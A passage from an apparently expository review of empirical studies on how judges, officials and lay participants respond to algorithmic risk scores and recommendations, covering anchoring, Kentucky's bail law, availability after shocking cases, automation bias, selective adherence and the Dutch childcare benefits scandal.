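The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of detention and the chance of release. The second line, for participants who saw scores, starts lower and rises faster than the first, and the two cross at a perceived risk of about 42 percent. Participants who saw scores were more lenient below that point and stricter above it. With a score, the chance of detention was 6.3 percentage points lower at a perceived risk of 30 percent and 8.7 points higher at 60 percent.

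Black defendants had higher perceived risk on average, so they gained less from the leniency and lost more from the strictness. Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if scores had improved people's estimates without changing their decision rule, and compared this with the fitted rule's predictions. The change in the rule reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. The "1.9%" in their abstract is this difference of 1.9 percentage points, an increase of about a third over the original gap.

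For loans, by contrast, participants who saw scores were stricter at almost every level of perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent had an 8.7 percent chance of rejection without a score and 18.8 percent with one. In the simulations, better estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2 to 14.9 percent, but the stricter rule raised them to 23.2 percent. The reported 8.3 percent cut in government aid is the difference between 14.9 and 23.2, again in percentage points, and amounts to about 10 percent fewer approved loans. However, its baseline is a hypothetical case in which scores affect only people's estimates. Compared with showing no scores, rejections rose by one percentage point.

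Scale distortion, one of the explanations for anchoring, could account for part of the loans result. Participants estimated the average risk of default at 38.5 percent without scores and 24.3 percent with them. Seeing the scores may have changed which numbers they used for "fairly risky" without changing their opinion of the applicants. The people making decisions would then still reject the worst fifth or so, as they did, and would look more risk-averse only because the risk estimates were lower.

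The pretrial result could also have a statistical cause. People who see the same score probably agree more about a defendant's risk, so the group's average estimate is closer to each person's own. Decisions would then appear to follow perceived risk more closely even if everyone's decision rule stayed the same. Green and Chen rule out the related possibility that scores only made people more confident in their estimates.

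If the change was real, participants didn't notice it. Those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. The participants were lay people making quick online judgements, with no professional sense of how to balance liberty against safety, so a judge with settled views on bail might be harder to influence.

### A recommendation on top of a score

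To reduce the jail population, Kentucky's legislature passed a law, effective 8 June 2011, that recommended release without money bail for all defendants with a low or moderate risk label and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the court employee a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The formula behind the labels stayed the same.

Money bail can be a heavy burden even when the sum looks modest. In 2018, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

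Following the recommendation in every case would have required a large change. About 90 percent of cases had a low or moderate label, but judges had been granting release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, in only 32 percent. After the law took effect, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants than among high-risk ones, from a starting level of 31 percent.

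After the law, defendants just below the cut-off between scores of 13 and 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Those below the cut-off had the recommendation, but they also had a better label and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Before the law, when the label and convictions differed in the same way but there was no recommendation, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. The recommendation therefore seems to account for the remaining 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of nearly 40 percent.

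The law also required court employees to mention the label, which had been optional, and that could explain part of the increase. Albright estimated how large a part by using the lower cut-off, between "low" and "moderate", where both groups had the same recommendation and only the label could matter. The label changed lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using labels in about 80 percent of cases. At the upper cut-off, the label's effect was at most 8.1 points, so the newly mentioned labels in the other 20 percent of cases explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, or 30 to 40 percent.

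This range allows for uncertainty about how often judges used the labels, but not for chance variation. The data cover less than three months before the law, so estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. Albright's other check, of people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, is reassuring. A "low risk" label could hardly have given judges new information about them, yet their rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent.

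### Protection from blame, or a new default?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but the opposite mistake, detaining a harmless defendant, stays hidden. In Albright's model, a judge chooses money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

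Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct and a 50 percent chance of being unable to pay bail. If the judge gives blame for misconduct a weight of 6 and detention a weight of 2, the expected blame from release is 1.2 and the expected harm from setting bail is 1, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release lets the judge pass some of the blame to the legislature, and its weight falls to 4, the expected blame drops to 0.8 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

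Albright tests the blame model against the theory that recommendations matter only because they convey information about risk, and the data clearly favour the blame model. Under the information theory, Kentucky's recommendation should have had no effect, because it followed mechanically from a label that judges could already hear.

However, they don't separate blame from several other explanations. The law made lenient bail the default, and people often stay with a default because departing from it takes effort. In Kentucky the effort was small, but a judge deciding a case in a few minutes may still prefer not to give a reason. The recommendation may also have worked as a frame by changing the judge's question from "why release this person?" to "why not?". Some judges may have changed their practice because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. All these explanations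 predict more lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for the rest.

Some evidence suggests that judges care about blame. Albright quotes a report that New York judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) reports that the sociologist Sino Esthappan found that judges often deferred to scores when they saw a charge as a matter of poverty or addiction. In such cases a mistake posed little risk to their reputation. This supports the idea that reputation matters, but it fits less well with the idea that a score protects judges well from blame. If it did, judges should value scores most when a mistake could most harm their reputation.

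Recommendations can also have a large effect outside the courts. Albright cites David Hausman's study of American immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not have been the only cause. The loss of a default would also explain the fall just as well as the loss of protection from blame.

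To distinguish the effect of a default from that of protection from blame, researchers could compare judges who are more and less exposed to public criticism. A default should affect an elected judge and one with a secure appointment about equally, but protection from blame should matter much more to the elected judge. An experiment could also vary whether the public learns that a judge followed a recommendation. Albright collected data on which Kentucky judges had faced a contested election, but used them to investigate why the recommendation helped white defendants more than Black ones.

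### Who benefited from Kentucky's recommendation

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants labeled low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. In the 2024 draft, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. The 2025 version of the paper leaves out this analysis.

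Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that judges in a 2019 study treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants but not for Black ones. Albright's 2024 analysis suggests that only a small part of the racial gap arises because judges read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. When the statistical model allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the gap shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

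Most of the gap arose because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Where the share of Black defendants was 10 points higher, the response was about 4 points weaker. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges less political cover in racially mixed places. That fits the blame model, but city judges may also have differed from rural ones in other ways, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural. Whatever the reason, an identically worded recommendation could widen the statewide racial gap even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

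## Availability: vivid cases and the decision to override

Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation by giving a brief reason, but the real reason may sometimes be another case that the judge can't forget. Suppose a judge detains anyone who seems more than 20 percent likely to miss court or commit a crime, and the next defendant's score corresponds to a 15 percent risk. The judge has just learned that police have charged a released defendant with murder. Remembering that case makes the new defendant's risk seem more like 25 percent, so the judge overrides the recommendation to release.

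A single recent case should rarely change an experienced judge's estimate of risk much. If a judge knows of 5,000 released defendants and 5 of them killed someone, a sixth killing raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. That increase can't justify adding ten percentage points to the estimate for an unrelated person. The examples a judge can remember are also lopsided, because nobody learns which detained defendants would have behaved well if released.

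A striking fact in the file can have a similar effect, by bringing alarming examples to mind or by drawing attention away from everything else. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer model the second possibility in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*. Judges in their model give too much weight to whatever stands out in a case, which depends on what they compare the case with. Availability works through memory rather than attention, but it also predicts that a reviewer will rely too heavily on one vivid detail.

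### The current charge in New York

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, reads the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They treated high-risk defendants as low-risk if the charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk if it was serious. Sunstein calls this "current offense bias" and considers it closely related to availability. A charge of armed robbery brings danger to mind more vividly than a string of old missed court dates.

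Representativeness, another of Tversky and Kahneman's shortcuts, could explain the same pattern. It means judging how likely something is by how much it resembles a typical example. A man accused of armed robbery fits the common idea of a dangerous defendant whether or not the judge remembers a particular robber. If availability is the cause, the charge should influence judges more after a memorable case, then less as the memory fades. Representativeness gives no reason to expect this change, and an average over several years of decisions can't show it.

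Some judges may also have thought that a serious charge deserved jail regardless of risk, which would depart from New York's bail law but would not mean they had misjudged the risk.

The charge was probably not the only fact that misled them. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts of each case, and decisions based on this "predicted judge" were better than the judges' own. So when judges departed from their usual practice, they tended to decide worse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that passing moods or conspicuous details, such as a defendant's appearance, caused the departures.

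RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that judges who depart from a tool's recommendation often do so because they penalize the grade of the charge and the criminal record more than the tool does. Judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, with no difference in recidivism. This suggests the additional penalties did little for public safety. Judges' ages, previous occupations and the areas they represented explained only about half of the variation in how often they followed the tool.

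### Mistakes that a judge's aims can't explain

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tried to distinguish judges' mistakes from their aims. They examined the 25 busiest judges in the data, who decided 243,118 cases between November 2008 and November 2013. For each judge, they asked whether any combination of aims and additional courtroom information could have led an accurate predictor to the same decisions. If none could, they concluded that the judge was making systematic mistakes.

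The test resembles the comparison of lenient and strict judges by Kleinberg and colleagues, but it counts every defendant whom even lenient judges detain as someone who would have missed court. Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 low-risk defendants, and 10 of the 95 miss court. Adding the other 5 gives a maximum of 15 who would miss court if all 100 were released. If a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants and 8 of them miss court, at most 7 of the 30 detained would have missed court, or 23 percent. The stricter judge fails the test if they detain those 30 but release people from a group in which 40 percent miss court.

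At least five of the 25 judges, or 20 percent, failed. The true share could be much higher, because a judge passes if any explanation works, however far-fetched.

The result depends on limiting what judges may care about, since a judge with a different aim for every defendant could justify any decision. In one version, Rambachan and Ludwig let judges be stricter with people charged with felonies, and they report that their findings hold under a range of such assumptions, so a wish to be tough on felonies doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. But that version only separates felonies from lesser offences, so a judge who is especially tough on the worst felonies could still look mistaken.

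The judges who made mistakes treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. A judge who looked mainly at the charge and neglected the rest of the record would do this, but so would a judge in a hurry. The finding is consistent with Sunstein's reading, but it doesn't show that availability was the cause.

### Longer sentences after a murder case

In the draft paper *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) tested whether a memorable case affects a judge's later decisions. The paper covers 117,915 felony sentences from 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, between March 2011 and December 2022. Srinivasan compared judges who had just sentenced someone for first-degree murder with judges in the same courthouse who had not. Before the murder sentencing, the two groups gave similar sentences for similar cases. In the ten days after it, the first group's sentences were 97 days longer, or 13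 percent of the average sentence. The effect faded over about 40 days.

The increase was larger for defendants who resembled the murderer. It was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race than for those of a different race, and 211 days larger for those charged with the more serious felonies than for those charged with lesser ones, although the second difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Srinivasan's abstract describes the effect as twice as large for similar defendants, but this understates the racial difference, because the 186-day gap is nearly twice the average effect. Unless same-race defendants were a small minority, sentences for the others can hardly have risen much.

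Srinivasan calls the result "anchoring-like". First-degree murder carries at least 20 years in prison, so these judges had recently thought about a very large number. But a large number alone doesn't explain why race mattered. Availability explains this more easily, because a defendant who resembles the murderer is more likely to remind the judge of the murder. It also explains why the effect faded. Srinivasan can't rule out anger, fear, or a temporary belief that violent crime had become more common. The result does count against a contrast effect, in which an ordinary crime seems mild after a murder and the judge gives a shorter sentence. A laboratory experiment had found such an effect.

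The size of the increase is less certain than the published p-values suggest. They were calculated as if each sentence were independent, but all the sentences a judge gives in the same ten days follow the same murder case. Serious felonies also made up about 2 percent more of these judges' cases during those days. Srinivasan adjusted for felony class, but the cases within each class may also have been more serious than usual.

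These sentencing decisions involved no algorithm, and sentencing someone is different from predicting what they will do. Still, the finding that one case can affect how an experienced judge treats other people for weeks probably carries over to the review of algorithmic recommendations. A risk score could help such a judge stay consistent, since it doesn't rise because of an unrelated murder, but only if the judge doesn't override it.

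### Bail judges who override a tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who did have a score. It uses data on 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges see a report that scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for a new arrest, about 16 percent of the total, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

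The report also contains facts that the tool doesn't use, such as homelessness, a description of the alleged crime and warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges usually decide based on this report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, to separate skill from strictness. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare those 80 with the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. The two groups will have the same rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) if the judge ranks defendants as the tool does, even if the judge is stricter than the tool's designers. If the judge ranks defendants less accurately, the group the judge released will have a higher rate.

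Nobody knows how the jailed low-scoring defendants would have behaved if released, so Angelova and colleagues estimated it from differences between judges, who receive cases almost at random. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate among low-scoring defendants against the share of those defendants whom the judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

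The judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. The journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same shares. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random.

The comparison with the tool is more reliable than the comparison with chance. The 90 percent figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, while the margin for the 69 percent figure is about 28 points. The 90 percent figure also changed little when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or the social cost of each kind of misconduct.

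The comparison with chance also relies heavily on the extended line. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among the 83 percent of defendants who were released, and the line implies a rate of 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Taken literally, these figures mean that only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, a lower rate than among those released. But the 14.7 percent estimate is uncertain by about two points, so the average judge may have done no worse than chance.

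### What the better judges did differently

Better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Their release rates also fell by nearly the same amount where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so how strongly the tool influenced them doesn't seem to explain the difference in skill. Years of experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

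Angelova and colleagues think the difference between the better and weaker judges comes from how each group uses facts that the tool lacks. They modeled each group's usual decisions from the tool's inputs, much like Kleinberg and colleagues' predicted judge. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

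Part of this contrast may come from luck, because Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges by how their decisions turned out, and a lucky judge could look better than the tool. Luck can't explain all of it, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise). The "better" group also includes every judge except those the data showed, with at least 90 percent probability, to be worse than the tool, so some of its members may not be better.

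The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult and people about whom the pretrial officer had noted a warning, even though those facts do predict misconduct. The weaker judges were therefore not just overreacting to the most alarming facts in the file.

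The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the tool's, and a model that included the additional facts from the report explained only 1 point of that difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that are unavailable to a tool, such as remorse, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. Either could contribute to the remaining 2.5 points.

Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from prediction. They more often required supervision or treatment for addiction, while the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, the better judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they were no better at spotting who is dangerous. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health,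 addiction and finances, and less to demographic facts such as race.

### After a shocking case

The most direct evidence on availability in the study comes from hearings held just after a judge handled a shocking case, in which police had arrested someone on pretrial release for a killing or another very serious violent crime. The judge was usually not the one who had released that person. Angelova and colleagues compared the judge's decisions about other defendants in the four shifts before the case and the four shifts after it:

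| Defendants and judges | Change in release rate (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −5.4 | ±3.3 |
| Weaker judges | −5.6 | ±4.3 |
| Better judges | +0.2 | ±4.3 |
| Non-white defendants | −10.0 | ±4.5 |
| White defendants | −0.7 | ±4.7 |
| On probation or parole | −9.4 | ±7.4 |
| Not on probation or parole | −3.6 | ±2.4 |

The drop in release rates was concentrated among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Judges overrode that recommendation about 5 percentage points more often than their usual rate of 12 percent. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had not learned anything lasting about risk.

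The case also gave judges little reason to change their decisions, since it involved a different defendant and such crimes are rare. Angelova and colleagues add that misconduct among released defendants hardly changed afterwards, as expected if judges were detaining people who posed no special risk. This evidence is weak because the estimate's margin of error is about five points.

The evidence that better judges react less is also suggestive. The two groups differ by 5.8 points, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference falls just short of statistical significance if they are independent. The racial difference is clearer. As in Cook County, the defendants who bore the consequences of someone else's crime were mostly those who resembled the judge's idea of the person who had committed it. Angelova and colleagues mention availability as a possible explanation, but they also cite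 research on representativeness. The two may work together. A shocking case can bring an example to mind, and the judge can then connect it with defendants who seem to resemble the offender.

The direct evidence for availability is weaker than the evidence for anchoring. Vaccaro and Waldo changed the scores themselves and measured how far people's ratings moved. Angelova and colleagues relied on shocking cases they didn't control, all in one city. They also couldn't observe what the judges remembered or how risky the judges thought each defendant was.

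### Elections and fear of blame

A judge may detain more people after a shocking case because it is a reminder of how much blame a mistake can bring, not because the defendants seem more dangerous. Albright proposed fear of blame as the motive for Kentucky's judges. Elections can help separate this motive from availability because they make a public mistake more damaging for a judge even when no new crime has occurred.

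Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, examined bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017. Just before the vote, those 17 became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. They had plenty of room to follow such recommendations more often, since judges released 67 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining across the whole period (reported in an appendix).

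Fear of blame explains this better than availability does. The date of an election doesn't affect which crimes a judge has recently seen, but a judge who releases someone against a tool's recommendation will find the decision hard to defend if that person commits a crime. After a shocking case, however, judges mostly became stricter with people the tool had rated low risk. Fear of blame is a less plausible explanation there, because a recommendation to release should give a judge some protection from blame.

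Availability and fear of blame are still hard to separate completely. Campaigns often feature crime, which could bring vivid cases to mind. People also rarely blame a judge for detaining a low-risk defendant, so a judge who fears blame might override a recommendation to release too. An experiment could distinguish the two causes by asking reviewers to estimate the risk before they decide, because availability should raise the estimate, while fear of blame should change only the decision.

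Other research suggests that public pressure affects how judges use scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges facing heavy caseloads and public scrutiny cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions in pretrial hearings. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* attributes Kentucky's limited response to mandatory risk scores to the politics of how judges get and keep their jobs. That response alone can't show whether judges feared voters or disagreed with the tool.

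Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct around the election and concluded that this kind of scrutiny doesn't make judges use the tool more effectively. But a real benefit could have been too small to detect, because only 20 percent of defendants had a recommendation to detain. If judges detained an additional tenth of that group, and 30 percent of those people would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, misconduct across all cases would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

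## Automation bias and selective adherence

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that, just before an election, the bail judges they studied became more likely to follow recommendations to detain. This was automation bias only if the judges overlooked evidence against a recommendation, and selective adherence only if they followed recommendations more readily when those matched what they already believed.

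Suppose a clerical error gives high risk scores to two defendants, a student with a steady job and a man who looks like the reviewer's idea of a criminal, and both files reveal the mistake. A reviewer with automation bias accepts both scores, while one with selective adherence rejects only the student's.

### What result would reveal each failure

To detect automation bias, researchers need to give one group advice that participants can see is wrong, and give a second group the same evidence without the advice. If only the advised group makes the mistake, the advice caused it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment of this kind. Participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, some with help from an AI that gave wrong advice about images with a 40/60 split. Those with the AI made more errors on these images than those without it,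 and almost none on the other images. The task was easy enough that they could have caught the AI's mistakes by looking at the images.

Researchers can also give two groups the same wrong advice, telling one group that it came from a machine and the other that it came from a person. Comparing the groups shows whether people defer more to a machine, but not how much they defer overall, because they may give in too easily to both sources.

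Testing for selective adherence requires a different experiment, in which the score and the facts stay the same and only the person in the file changes. It also requires a group of reviewers who see no score, because a prejudiced reviewer may treat one defendant more harshly even without one. Researchers can attribute to the score only the increase in that difference in treatment among reviewers who see it.

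Reviewers can favour advice that matches their own view even when no stereotype is involved. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system, and the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement. ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023) reports that officers kept to their own view when the system disagreed, even when it explained its recommendation. This is not necessarily a bias, because an officer who would have made the same choice anyway isn't really following the system, and an officer with good judgement has some reason to doubt a source that contradicts it. It becomes a mistake when the officer is confident because of a stereotype or despite good evidence that the system is more accurate.

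### A low score for a good teacher

The American teacher Sarah Wysocki lost her job because of an algorithmic score, despite a good record and reputation. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands based on a similar case. Participants played school board members who had to choose which one of three teachers, all hired for a trial year, would not have their contract renewed.

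Participants saw a small table with a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 for the teacher's future performance. The evaluation was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. The scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 never had the negative evaluation, and in some versions she had the positive one. The written evaluations therefore served as a warning that the score might be wrong.

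Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The first two experiments used members of the public, since parents and other local residents can sit on Dutch school boards. The third used civil servants from national and local government. This table gives the share of participants who followed the score and dropped the teacher with the 4:

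| Experiment | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (citizens) | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (citizens) | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (civil servants) | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find automation bias in any of the three experiments. The differences in the first two were well within chance, and in the third the civil servants followed the algorithm's advice significantly less often than the consultants' advice (p = 0.006). The abstract is easy to misread because it describes the third experiment as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias", when the first two experiments had found none.

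Together, the first two experiments rule out a large effect among citizens. About 10.5 percent followed the consultants and, allowing for the margin of error, about 8 to 15 percent followed the algorithm. So if the word "algorithm" made citizens more deferential, it affected at most about one in twenty.

The experiments reveal less about automation bias in the full sense. They had no comparison group that chose without a score, so we can't tell how many participants the score misled. Some who dropped the teacher with the 4 may not have been paying attention, since 7 to 9 percent of citizens dropped the teacher whom neither the score nor the evaluation ranked last. Participants also saw the contradiction beside the score, so the results don't cover reviewers who never open the file.

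The score was not clearly wrong either. It was supposedly 95 percent accurate, while the personnel officer's opinion came with no accuracy figure. A participant who believed the 95 percent figure had good reason to follow the score, yet about four in five citizens instead dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. If the figure was right, they relied on the score too little. They may have doubted the figure, or found a description of a person more convincing than a number.

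### When the machine marks too harshly

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, used advice that was plainly wrong. They sent 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with a recommended grade of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI system. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. In the harsh version four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version only one was correct, and the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grade. The table shows how far it was from the fair grade on average:

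| Recommended grade | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 3 points too high | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the recommended grade was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The reported 22 percent increase is based on an estimated difference of 0.30 points (margin of error about 0.2), adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14 percent. When the recommended grade was too high, the AI label made no detectable difference, but that estimate is much less precise, and its margin of error includes an increase as large as the one for grades that were too low.

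This is better evidence of automation bias than the Dutch experiments, because the list contradicted the grade and teachers only had to count. But the label accounts for a small part of the error. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade were still 1.4 points off, almost half of the original mistake. The study had no group without a recommended grade, so some of that gap may reflect the teachers' own standards. Several wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when grading, which would also help explain why they left lenient grades further from the benchmark than harsh ones.

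It is unclear why the AI label mattered only for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the teachers' view of the AI's ability, but their account is inconsistent. In one passage they link the AI label to higher perceived competence, and in another they report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

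The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but it was not clear among the others. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but they do not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology are better at catching its mistakes.

In Allegheny County, harsh errors remained after review more often than lenient ones. But screeners there needed a supervisor's approval to override a harsh label, while the Greek teachers could enter any grade.

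The size of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that complex tasks and time pressure can increase the bias and that accountability to others reduces it. A bail judge who has a few minutes to read a long report may therefore miss contradictions that a survey participant would catch in a three-row table. But the judge is also more exposed to public criticism than an anonymous participant, which should reduce the bias.

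### A Moroccan name on the same file

In their second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence. For half of the participants, the teacher with the score of 4 had a typical Dutch surname. For the other half she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. The analysis covers only participants of Dutch descent. These are the shares who dropped her:

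| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | +1.0 |
| 792 citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% | +6.7 |
| 1,203 civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% | −3.2 |
| 1,203 civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% | −3.6 |

Among citizens, 12.3 percent dropped the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent the one with the Dutch name, when advice from machines and people is counted together. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively, whichever source it comes from. The difference is significant in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). When they left out people who had not read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5 against 7 percent and was no longer significant.

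The difference was 6.7 percentage points among people who thought consultants had produced the score, but only 1.0 among those who thought an algorithm had. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected a larger difference for the algorithm, because people might feel that a seemingly neutral calculation justified acting on a prejudice. They point out that the two differences are not significantly different from each other (p = 0.147), so the effect could be equally strong for both sources. The experiment contains very little direct evidence of selective adherence to algorithms.

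Prejudice alone could also explain the citizens' choices. Some participants may have been more willing to drop El Amrani whatever her score was, and the study cannot rule this out because the Moroccan name always went with the lowest score. The researchers could have tested this by also giving the Moroccan name to a teacher with an 8. If participants were simply prejudiced, they would drop her more often than a Dutch teacher with the same score, whereas selective adherence would lead them to hold the name against her only when her score was low.

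### The childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to drop the teacher with the Moroccan name (p = 0.020). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to a scandal that had just brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications that seemed likely to be fraudulent, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials then checked the flagged applications by hand. They wrongly accused many families, mostly with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that ran to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up.

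The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* came out in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the civil servants answered the survey in February. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of algorithms in public bodies. Both the scandal and the experiment involved an algorithm, an official and a person with a Moroccan background, so participants could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

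The scandal explains fairly well why the civil servants distrusted the algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. The scandal is a less certain explanation for their reaction to the teacher's name. They may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because a panel with links to the government ran the survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this plausible but think the reaction was genuine. They doubt that professional training explains it, because other research has found discrimination among highly educated officials. There is no comparable survey from before the scandal to test these explanations. The civil servants were also older and better educated than the citizens, and more of them were men.

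The scandal shows that human checks can fail to stop a discriminatory algorithm. The Dutch data protection authority found discrimination both in the automated selection and in the officials' investigations. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as a real case of the pattern in their second experiment. But officials who trusted every flag would have made many of the same false accusations, because the flags already singled out foreign nationals. Selective adherence would mean that officials dismissed flags more readily for families with similar files but only Dutch nationality.

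### Race and the pull of a score

In Kentucky, most of the racial gap in the response to the bail recommendation came from differences between judges with different caseloads. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested experimentally whether the same people use scores differently for Black and white defendants. Their 554 online participants each read short profiles of 25 defendants, which included race, and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. About half also saw a score, given as a percentage, from a model that did not use race and had an AUC of 0.67.

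Because both groups judged defendants from the same pool of 500, Green and Chen could compare the average estimates for each defendant with and without the score:

influence = (average with score − average without score) / (score − average without score)

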